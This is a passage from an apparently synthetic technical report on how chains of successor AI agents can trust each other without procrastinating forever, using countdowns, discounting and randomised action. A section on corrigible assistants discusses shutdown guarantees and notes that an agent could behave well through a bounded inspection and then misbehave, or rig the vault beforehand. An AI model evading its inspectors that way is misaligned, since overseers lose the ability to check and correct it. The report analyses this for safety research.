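| $\omega \cdot 2$ | One number, and a second when the first runs out |
| $\omega^2$ | How many such numbers they will get, and then each number |

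With $\omega \cdot 2$, for example, the first agent might pass on $\omega + 12$. If the button still isn't ready after 12 more deferrals, the agent in charge holds $\omega$ and can make a new estimate. A designer who lets agents extend a fixed deadline has to limit the total extension in advance, but here the designer limits only the number of extensions. With $\omega^2$, even that limit can be set later.

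Theories can follow the same pattern. Let $T_\omega$ contain the axioms of all the theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$ An agent that uses $T_\omega$ has reflection for each of these theories, so it can choose a successor with 12 or 5,000 layers once it knows how many handovers the work needs, but it can't choose one that uses $T_\omega$.

The freedom to choose the number is also the main weakness. An agent that gains by waiting could pass $10^{100}$ to its successor, and the countdown would still be valid.

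An agent also has to prove that its countdown will end, and larger ordinals require a stronger theory. PA can prove this for countdowns from $\omega$, $\omega^2$, $\omega^\omega$ and every other ordinal below a limit called $\varepsilon_0$, but Gerhard Gentzen showed that it can't for $\varepsilon_0$. This limit is unlikely to matter in the button example. Still, an agent can't get more flexibility just by choosing a larger ordinal, because it also needs axioms strong enough to prove that the countdown ends.

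### One theory for every agent

In the descending chain, each agent's theory differs from its predecessor's, which is awkward for an agent that wants to change only a small part of itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a way for all the agents to keep the same theory. The method is called *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming technique of writing one piece of code that works for many types of data.

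In outline, we add to PA a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for an unspecified counting number. The new theory $T$ has, for every formula $\varphi$, the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \to \big(\Box_T\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa-1)\big).$$

An agent that uses $T$ can therefore trust a proof in $T$ if $\kappa$ is above 0 and the agent reads the conclusion with $\kappa$ lowered by one. All the agents have the same axioms, word for word, but the value that $\kappa$ stands for counts down from one agent to the next.

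Unlike full reflection, this does not make $T$ inconsistent. The new axioms are vacuously true when $\kappa$ is 0. Suppose they are true when $\kappa$ is some number $k$. Then every theorem $\varphi(\kappa)$ of $T$ is true for $k$, which is what the axioms mean when $\kappa$ is $k+1$. By induction, they are true for every value of $\kappa$.

Suppose the guardians' goal is "the vault stays shut for the next $\kappa$ steps", counting the present one. A guardian keeps the door shut on its own step, and its successor will act only if it has a proof in $T$ that it will meet the same goal. If $\kappa$ is 0, the goal is met trivially. Otherwise the axiom lets the guardian conclude that the vault will stay shut for $\kappa - 1$ steps from the successor's turn onwards, and adding its own step gives $\kappa$. It can therefore accept a successor with the same theory and the same goal. Since the theorems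 of $T$ hold for every value of $\kappa$, the vault stays shut forever.

The button's agents get less out of it. An agent that wants to wait has to allow for the possibility that $\kappa$ is 0, in which case the axiom gives it no reason to trust its successor's proof. It can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses. This blocks the procrastination paradox, but it also stops the agent from relying on a successor's judgement when the delay would be useful, for example because the successor will know where the button is. (The two examples are inferences from the axiom.)

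Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded that technical methods could avoid the Löbian obstacle but that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. One such puzzle is that $T$ proves that if $\kappa$ is above 0, $T$ is consistent, but never proves that $\kappa$ is above 0. The agent relies on copies of itself for an unspecified number of steps, although nothing in its situation corresponds to that number.

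### Why not make every chain well-founded?

Some people think this machinery makes the button problem look harder than it is. The agents' argument is a recursion without a base case, and the standard fix is to make the recursion well-founded. If the relation between an agent and its successor is well-founded, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent built it that way, the chain of successors has to end and some agent must press the button.

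This is right as long as the last agent knows it is last and presses instead of doing nothing. So in practice, the first agent has to build the relation in.

With bounded horizons and countdowns, agents can no longer trust their equals without limit. In a well-founded ordering nothing comes below itself, so no agent may leave the button to an exact copy of itself. Nor can two agents that take turns each rely on the other, because going back and forth between them would be an endless descent. Yet an agent that has found no fault in its own reasoning seems to have no reason to trust a copy of itself any less, and the people who started work on the Löbian obstacle hoped to justify this kind of trust.

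Requiring a well-founded relation between agents would also be a bad rule for the vault. The last guardian would have no successor, even though the vault must be guarded forever and trust between guardians was doing no harm. It seems better to attach the countdown to the postponed act and leave the succession unlimited. A chain that has to press the button infinitely often could then start a new countdown after each press.

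### Learning from a finite number of trials

So far, the agents have known how their world works. An agent that has to find this out by experiment can still carry a countdown, but it can't learn from the countdown which button is right. A bounded horizon helps such an agent in a way that a countdown does not.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which goals in temporal logic an agent can learn to achieve with a guarantee. Their agent acts in a *Markov decision process*, a world with finitely many states where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. The guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), requires that for any chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the agent finds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a way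 of acting whose chance of success is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

They proved that a goal has such a guarantee exactly when its success or failure is always settled by a fixed finite horizon. "Someone presses by step 10" is such a goal, but the button goal and the vault goal are not.

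The example uses two worlds. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ at each attempt, action 2 leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that keeps choosing the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, and one that keeps choosing the wrong action never reaches it.

Until the agent has seen one of these rare moves, it can only guess which world it is in. The chance of seeing one in $N$ trials is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, and to meet the guarantee in both worlds the agent needs at least

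$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. With $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 1,600 trials if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, the algorithms needed many more trials as $p$ fell.

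The goal "never enter the dead end" fails in the same two worlds, so a prohibition has no advantage here. A proof that the vault is always shut rules out every bad day. But a thousand harmless trials of a lever leave open a small chance of harm on each pull, which makes harm nearly certain over an endless future.

A bounded horizon removes the difficulty by making rare events unimportant. Suppose only the first 100 steps count and $p$ is one in a million. The right action then reaches the goal with probability about 0.0001 and the wrong one with probability 0, so an agent that guesses wrongly is still within 0.0001 of the best possible success probability. The agent therefore meets the guarantee even though it almost certainly fails at the task.

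The horizon can depend on the accuracy required. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that it is enough if, for each acceptable error, some finite number of steps determines a history's score to within that error. The button goal still fails this test, because even after a long wait the score could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

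An agent can also get the guarantee for any goal in temporal logic, including an unbounded one, if it is told how quickly its runs settle into a set of states they cannot leave. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure this by how long a run must be to have visited every state in some such set twice, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

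Knowing only the smallest transition probability is enough to calculate an upper limit on this time, but the limit may be too large to be useful. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula from Perez and colleagues gives a limit of about 600 billion steps.

Reaching a goal once takes less information than reaching it repeatedly. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) let the agent sample any action in any state. To reach a target once, it is enough for the agent to know an upper limit on the expected time before the world settles into its long-run behaviour. To visit a target infinitely often, they prove that the agent must also know a lower limit on certain transition probabilities. Trust in a successor's proofs showed no such difference, because 1-consistency covers both goals.

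An agent that doesn't know the smallest transition probability can still learn to reach its goal, though it won't know when it has learned. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), the agent guesses that this probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and demands more accuracy and confidence at each stage. The guess is eventually low enough, and the chances of failure at each stage add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, the agent therefore always finds a best way of acting.

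When the agent reaches that stage depends on the unknown probabilities. The promise has the same form as "from some time on, the vault is shut for ever", so no finite run of good results can confirm that the agent has reached that stage.

### Checking a successor for a limited time

A horizon can also make it possible to check an agent whose code nobody trusts. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies *corrigible* assistants, which let people correct them and switch them off. In his model, an assistant plays $T$ rounds with a human who can shut it down, and it may create further agents. Any agent it creates must obey the same shutdown rules in all future rounds and may create only agents that do the same.

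Nayebi's assistant copies its own values into every agent it creates and does not examine proofs from these successors. The values are five separate scores, weighted so that deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects all come before the task.

He gives a limit on the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible during the $T$ rounds. It is a measure of the errors in learning and planning, multiplied by a constant and by

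$$1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \cdots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the assistant values later rounds. Each extra round adds a larger term, so the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows.

The theorem's conditions make this worse than it looks. They require several safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of the margins is smaller than the lowest of these weights, while $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the sum is 111 for three rounds and more than a billion for ten, so the errors would have to be minute for the limit to mean anything. (Nayebi does not draw this conclusion, which follows by arithmetic from the conditions he states.)

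If someone tampers with an agent, its descendants may not inherit the right values, and an inspector has to judge unfamiliar code. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Given any program, we can build an agent that idles while the program runs and misbehaves if the program halts, so a general test for misbehaviour would solve the halting problem.

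The inspector can run the agent for a limited number of steps $H$ and watch what it does. Nayebi claims that an efficient randomised procedure can decide whether the agent has any chance of misbehaving within $H$ steps, without the inspector having to learn anything but the answer. He calls short horizons a "decidable island".

As stated, the claim seems too strong for agents that make random choices. Such an agent could randomly guess an answer to a hard puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is correct. To know whether the agent has any chance of misbehaving, the inspector would have to work out whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general. Repeated runs can show that misbehaviour is unlikely, which may be enough in practice.

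Even a perfect check of $H$ steps will pass an agent that behaves through step $H$ and opens the vault on the next step. The inspector could repeat the check before each new stretch of $H$ steps, but by then the agent may already have rigged the door to open no matter what anyone does.

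## Can a preference for sooner replace a deadline?

With a deadline of step 10, a press on step 10 counts as a complete success, but a press one step later has no value. *Discounting* hurries the agents more gently, by lowering the value of a press a little with each step of delay. It sets no last step, so nobody has to know in advance how long the work will take, and a late press is still better than none.

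### The jump at the end of an endless wait

Suppose a history scores 1 if someone ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does. A press on step 1,000,000 then scores the same as a press on step 10. The later the press, the closer the history is to the one in which nobody ever presses, but its score stays at 1 instead of approaching 0. The score is therefore *discontinuous*, meaning that two histories can agree for any finite number of steps and still differ in score by 1.

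A goal with no deadline can mislead an agent that takes the best-looking action at each step. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a world of two states, 0 and 1. The agent chooses the next state freely, and its goal is to reach state 1 eventually. It can always get there in one step, so whatever it does now, the best score it can still achieve is 1. Staying in state 0 therefore counts as an optimal choice every time, but an agent that always makes this choice never reaches state 1 and scores 0. The paper fixes this with a timer. The agent works out the shortest time in which it can still get the best score and treats that as its deadline. The paper also notes that with ordinary discounted rewards, taking the best-looking action at each step is optimal.

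We can discount the button goal by giving a press on step $k$ a score of $\lambda^k$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1/2$, a press scores 1 on step 0, 1/2 on step 1, and about 0.001 on step 10. As the press comes later, its score approaches 0, the score for never pressing, so the jump is gone.

The vault's score also jumps, but in the other direction. A history in which the vault first opens on day $k$ scores 0 for every $k$, and the history in which it never opens scores 1. This jump gives no one a reason to wait. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) extend the notion of safety to scores. They call a score safe if, whenever a history scores less than some value $v$, a finite beginning is enough to show that it does. The vault's score is safe by this definition, but the undiscounted button's score is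 not. A score is co-safe if a finite beginning is always enough to show that a history scores more than $v$, whenever it does. Scores that are both safe and co-safe are exactly the ones they call discounting. For such a score and any tolerance, there is a length such that any two histories that agree for that long have scores within that tolerance of each other.

They also prove that a numerical score is safe exactly when "the score is at least $v$" is an ordinary safety goal for every $v$. For the button with $\lambda = 1/2$, "the score is at least 1/8" means that someone presses by step 3. Discounting therefore amounts to an endless series of deadlines, with a small loss for missing each one. But "the score is more than 0" means only that someone presses eventually, which is the original liveness goal, so an agent that was content with any positive score could still wait forever. (The button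 examples are applications of the theorem and do not come from the paper.)

### Turning a discounted total into a safety goal

Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to let agents with the guardians' theories pursue more than a prohibition. Let $u_a(t)$ be the utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects on step $t$ if it takes action $a$ now, and let $u_f(t)$ be the same for the fallback action. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of step $t$, and suppose that all the weights add up to a finite number $c$. Before it takes action $a$, the agent needs a proof that

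$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,u_a(t)\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,u_f(t).$$

No program can add up infinitely many terms one by one, so this is not yet a condition that a program can check. Fallenstein and Soares replace it with a statement about finite sums. For all numbers $m$ and $n$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,u_a(t)\ +\sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\ \ \ge\ \ \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,u_f(t).$$

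The left side is what action $a$ earns up to step $m$, plus the most it could earn afterwards. The right side is what the fallback earns up to step $n$.

The two statements are equivalent. Suppose the first is true. No utility exceeds 1, so the left side of the second is at least the full total for $a$. By the first statement, that is at least the full total for the fallback, which is at least the fallback's total up to step $n$ because no utility is negative. Conversely, suppose the second statement is true for all $m$ and $n$. As $m$ grows, the weight of the remaining steps shrinks to 0, so the left side approaches the full total for $a$. As $n$ grows, the right side approaches the full total for the fallback. The inequality also holds in the limit, which gives the first statement.

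The infinite sum in the second statement equals $c$ minus the sum of the weights up to step $m$. If the utilities, the weights and $c$ are all fractions that a program can compute, the program only has to compare two fractions for any $m$ and $n$. The full statement is that this check succeeds for all $m$ and $n$, so it is a Π1 sentence. To do the subtraction, the agent has to know $c$, not just that the total is finite.

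The infinite sequence of sound theories built for the vault therefore works here too, and agents can pass down a goal that rewards action without needing more trust than a prohibition requires.

The form of the inequality matters. "At least as good" is a Π1 sentence, but "strictly better" is a Σ1 sentence, because it is true exactly when some finite stretch shows that $a$ has already earned more than the fallback ever could. An agent that wants its successor to make strict improvements would need to trust that the successor's theory is 1-consistent. It can avoid this by asking for an improvement of at least some stated amount, such as 1/1,000, which is a Π1 sentence again. (This is an inference from the derivation.)

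### The button with halving weights

Suppose the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agents earn one unit of utility on every step from the press onwards. Pressing now is then worth

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots = 1.$$

Pressing one step later loses the first term and is worth 1/2. Each further step of delay halves the value again, and never pressing is worth 0.

If the fallback is to press now, an agent that wants to wait needs a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. This is refuted by the case $m = 0$ and $n = 1$, where the inequality fails. An agent that waits earns nothing on step 0 and at most 1/2 afterwards, whereas an agent that presses has already earned 3/4 by the end of step 1. PA can do this arithmetic, so no consistent theory that contains PA proves that waiting is at least as good. With this goal, the agents that waited forever, even though their consistent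 theories proved that someone would press, would all press immediately.

The agents can still delegate when delegation is useful. Suppose the present agent can only press the button halfway, which earns a quarter of a unit per step and is worth 1/4 in total. A better-equipped successor has a fallback action that earns half a unit per step, starting one step later. That is also worth 1/4, so handing over is at least as good as pressing halfway, and the successor may find something better.

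Exponential weights like these also avoid the moving deadline that arose when each agent counted "within ten steps from now" from its own turn. If each agent counts the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from its own turn, all values increase by the same factor, so the agents still rank their options the same way. This doesn't work for every discount. With the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which also add up to 1, pressing $k$ steps from now is worth $1/(k+1)$. Suppose the agent in charge on step 10 can increase the benefit by half if it waits one step. Seen from step 0, waiting raises the value from 1/11 to 1.5/12, so the first agent wants it to wait. But if the later agent counts from its own turn, waiting lowers the value from 1 to 0.75, so it presses.

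### What impatience costs

With halving weights, agents refuse many worthwhile delays, because a one-step delay has to double the lasting benefit before they accept it. Suppose that waiting one step to clean the contacts would permanently raise the button's benefit from 1 to 1.5 units per step. By waiting, the agents would earn 148.5 units over the first 100 steps instead of 100. But after discounting, waiting is worth only 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 times as much as pressing at once, so they don't wait.

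If the weights fall by only 1% per step, the agents will wait up to 40 steps for the same improvement. Even so, a good 1,000 steps away has a weight of

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

so one unit now counts for more than 20,000 units on that later step. Harm has the same weight, and an agent could accept a disaster on step 1,000 for a trivial gain today.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, tentatively suggested that agents might want a continuous utility function. She asked whether there is any time $t$ such that a wonderful human civilisation that exists for $t$ steps and then dies is almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. If utility is continuous, the answer must be yes, because the two histories are identical for the first $t$ steps and their values must therefore be close when $t$ is large. For example, if each year of civilisation is worth one unit of utility,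 discounted by 1% per year, a civilisation that ends after 459 years has 99% of the value of one that never ends.

Many people would reject this, and they don't have to give up the whole remedy to do so. Procrastination comes from a downward jump in value at the end of an endless wait. A utility function could give a large bonus to a civilisation that lasts forever, which is an upward jump like the vault's, and still discount the press of the button. By Boker and colleagues' definition such a score is safe, so "the value is at least 0.9" is still a safety goal. The price is that comparing two actions may no longer give a Π1 sentence, because no finite stretch shows that the fallback has earned the bonus. (The combination is an inference from their definitions.)

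Discounting can also stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, analyse when this happens and recommend minimising true costs, such as time or energy, instead of tuning an arbitrary discount factor. For example, suppose that every step without a press costs 1, and that pressing costs 150 once and ends the costs. Without discounting, waiting forever costs infinitely much, so the agent presses. With a discount of 1% per step, waiting forever costs only

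$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots = 100,$$

so the agent never presses. It has made no mistake about what its successors will do, because by its own measure an unpressed button is the better outcome.

An impatient agent may also prefer a quick gamble to a slow but certain success. Suppose that one plan presses the button immediately with probability 70% and otherwise breaks it, and another is certain to press it after ten steps. With a discount of 10% per step, the certain plan is worth only about 0.35, so the agent gambles. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that if a run ends as soon as it succeeds or fails, the discounted value is never more than the probability of success and favours early success. It adds that if every run lasts a fixed number of steps, with a reward only at the end, discounting multiplies all rewards by the same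 factor, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

With a discount factor close enough to 1, an agent puts the probability of success first and uses speed only to choose between plans that are equally likely to succeed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that how close the factor must be depends on the problem. In the example, a factor above about 0.965 is enough. If the certain plan took 1,000 steps, the factor would have to exceed about 0.9996. So a designer who doesn't know how long good plans take can't choose a safe factor, just as they can't choose a safe deadline.

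The discount weights must also shrink faster than the benefits grow. Fallenstein and Soares assume that utility is at most 1 on each step. If the benefit of a press tripled with each step of waiting while the weights halved, each delay would increase the discounted value by half, and the agents would wait forever.

### Discounting in temporal logic

Designers who write goals in temporal logic can discount the words "eventually" and "always" directly. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) do this for linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic for statements about a single history. They allow any discount that falls at every step and tends to 0, such as $\lambda^i$ or $1/(i+1)$. They regard the difference between near and far as a matter of degree, whereas deadlines divide the future into finitely many zones. Their logic also keeps the ordinary "eventually", so a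 designer can discount one part of a goal and leave another undiscounted.

A program can decide whether every run of a finite-state system reaches a given score. For exponential discounts, this problem is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. If the logic also allows goals to be combined by averaging two scores, some questions become undecidable, even with a single discount function. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends the approach to a logic that describes the strategies of several agents.

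Under exponential discounting with discount factor $\lambda$, a goal of the form "eventually" scores $\lambda^n$ if the event first happens on step $n$. A goal of the form "always" scores $1-\lambda^n$ if the first violation happens on step $n$, and 1 if there is none, so late violations are barely penalized. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a guardian that opens the vault door on step 1,000 scores 0.99996, almost as much as one that keeps it shut forever.

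A plan can even get a respectable score on a contradictory goal. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) considers goals of the form "always $p$, and eventually not $p$". For the vault, this means keeping it shut forever and also opening it at some point, which no plan can satisfy in ordinary logic. With discounting, a plan's score on the combined goal is the lower of its scores on the two parts, so the best plan is to open the door when those scores are about equal. With $\lambda = 0.99$, that happens after about 69 steps, and the plan scores about 0.5.

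In return, an agent in an unknown world can learn to achieve discounted goals with a PAC guarantee, which is not available for the ordinary button and vault goals. Alur and colleagues choose a horizon $T$ of at least $\log\varepsilon/\log\lambda$ steps, after which nothing can change the score by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortest such horizon is 459 steps. The agent then learns to do well over that horizon. As with a bounded horizon, rare disasters usually come too late to count.

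Discounting preserves more distinctions between goals than a bounded horizon does. If only the first $H$ steps exist, "$p$ happens infinitely often" and "from some time on, $p$ always holds" both mean that $p$ holds on the last step. With discounting, the first goal rewards frequent occurrences of $p$, and the second rewards a long unbroken stretch of $p$ that starts early.

Discounting different parts of a goal at different rates can require an agent to have unlimited memory. In Alur and colleagues' example, the agent spends a random number of steps in a starting state, then must decide how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third. The best length for the second stay increases with the length of the first, which has no upper limit. In a chain of successors, each agent would have to pass on an exact count of the steps so far. If all parts of the goal have the same discount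 factor, a finite memory is enough.

An onlooker can judge whether a chain meets a discounted goal without reading any code, but this may take a long time. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2026) proves that in general no fixed delay is long enough for an exact verdict. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the target is at least 1/2. A chain that earns nothing on the first step and one unit on every later step totals exactly 1/2. The onlooker can never confirm that the chain will meet the target, because missing a unit on any later step would put the total below 1/2. If an error of 1/1,000 is acceptable, ten steps are enough, because the remaining weights add up to less than that.

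### Pressing at random

Making the agents act partly at random can also get the button pressed without a deadline. Suppose that, as long as the button is unpressed, each agent presses it with probability at least 1%, whatever has happened before. The probability that nobody has pressed it after $n$ steps is at most $0.99^n$, which tends to 0, so somebody eventually presses it with probability 1. If each agent's probability is exactly 1%, this takes 100 steps on average, and the chance of waiting more than 459 steps is below 1%. But the button isn't certain to be pressed by any particular step, because any finite run of waits has a positive probability.

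The probability of pressing must not shrink too quickly along the chain. If the agents press with probabilities 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that the button is still unpressed after the agent with probability $1/N^2$ has acted is

$$\Big(1-\frac14\Big)\Big(1-\frac19\Big)\cdots\Big(1-\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)=\frac{N+1}{2N}.$$

If successive agents press the button with independent probabilities 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance that it is still unpressed falls from 3/4 after the first agent to 2/3, then 5/8, and approaches 1/2. Every agent has some chance of pressing, but with probability 1/2 nobody ever does. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the button is still unpressed after $n$ agents is $1/(n+1)$, so somebody presses it with probability 1, but the average wait is infinite. In general, if the draws are independent and no agent is certain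 to press, the probability of an eventual press is 1 exactly when the individual probabilities add up to infinity.

A fixed minimum also makes successors easy to check. "The agent in charge presses with probability at least 1% while the button is unpressed, and appoints only agents that do the same" is an invariant, like the one for the vault's careful guardians. Each agent can check it for its own successor. As with a countdown, consistency is trust enough, and the invariant guarantees a press with probability 1. "Presses with some positive probability" is an invariant too, but the chain with probabilities 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 satisfies it, so it isn't enough. (The use of the minimum as an invariant is the report's own inference.)

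The check has to look at the agents' code, because their behaviour can't show for certain whether they follow the rule. If every agent presses with probability 1%, a run of 1,000 waits has probability 0.00004, which would make most onlookers suspicious but wouldn't prove that any agent broke the rule. The randomness also has to be real. If the agents use a program that produces random-looking numbers from a fixed starting value, the whole history is determined in advance, and "someone presses" is an ordinary Σ1 sentence again.

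Some models of imperfectly rational agents produce this kind of randomness without a special rule. In one common model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, where $U$ is its expected utility and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If pressing and waiting look equally good, the agent presses with probability 1/2, and the button goes unpressed for only a few steps. But if waiting seems better by 0.01 because it saves electricity, an agent with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ presses with probability about 0.00005. If each successor is more reliable than the last, these probabilities can shrink fast enough for the button to stay unpressed forever.

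Permanent randomness has a drawback even when it works. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies a learner that takes a random action with a fixed probability at each step. The learner's estimates lead to a best way of acting, but its own behaviour stays measurably worse than that while it keeps acting at random. In the button case, a random press may happen while people are in the room. With a 1% chance per step, a ten-step meeting has almost a 10% chance of interruption, so the agents should draw at random only when a press is allowed.

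The same habit defeats the goal of keeping the vault shut. If each guardian has at least a 1% chance of opening the door on its own day, then with probability 1 some guardian eventually opens it.
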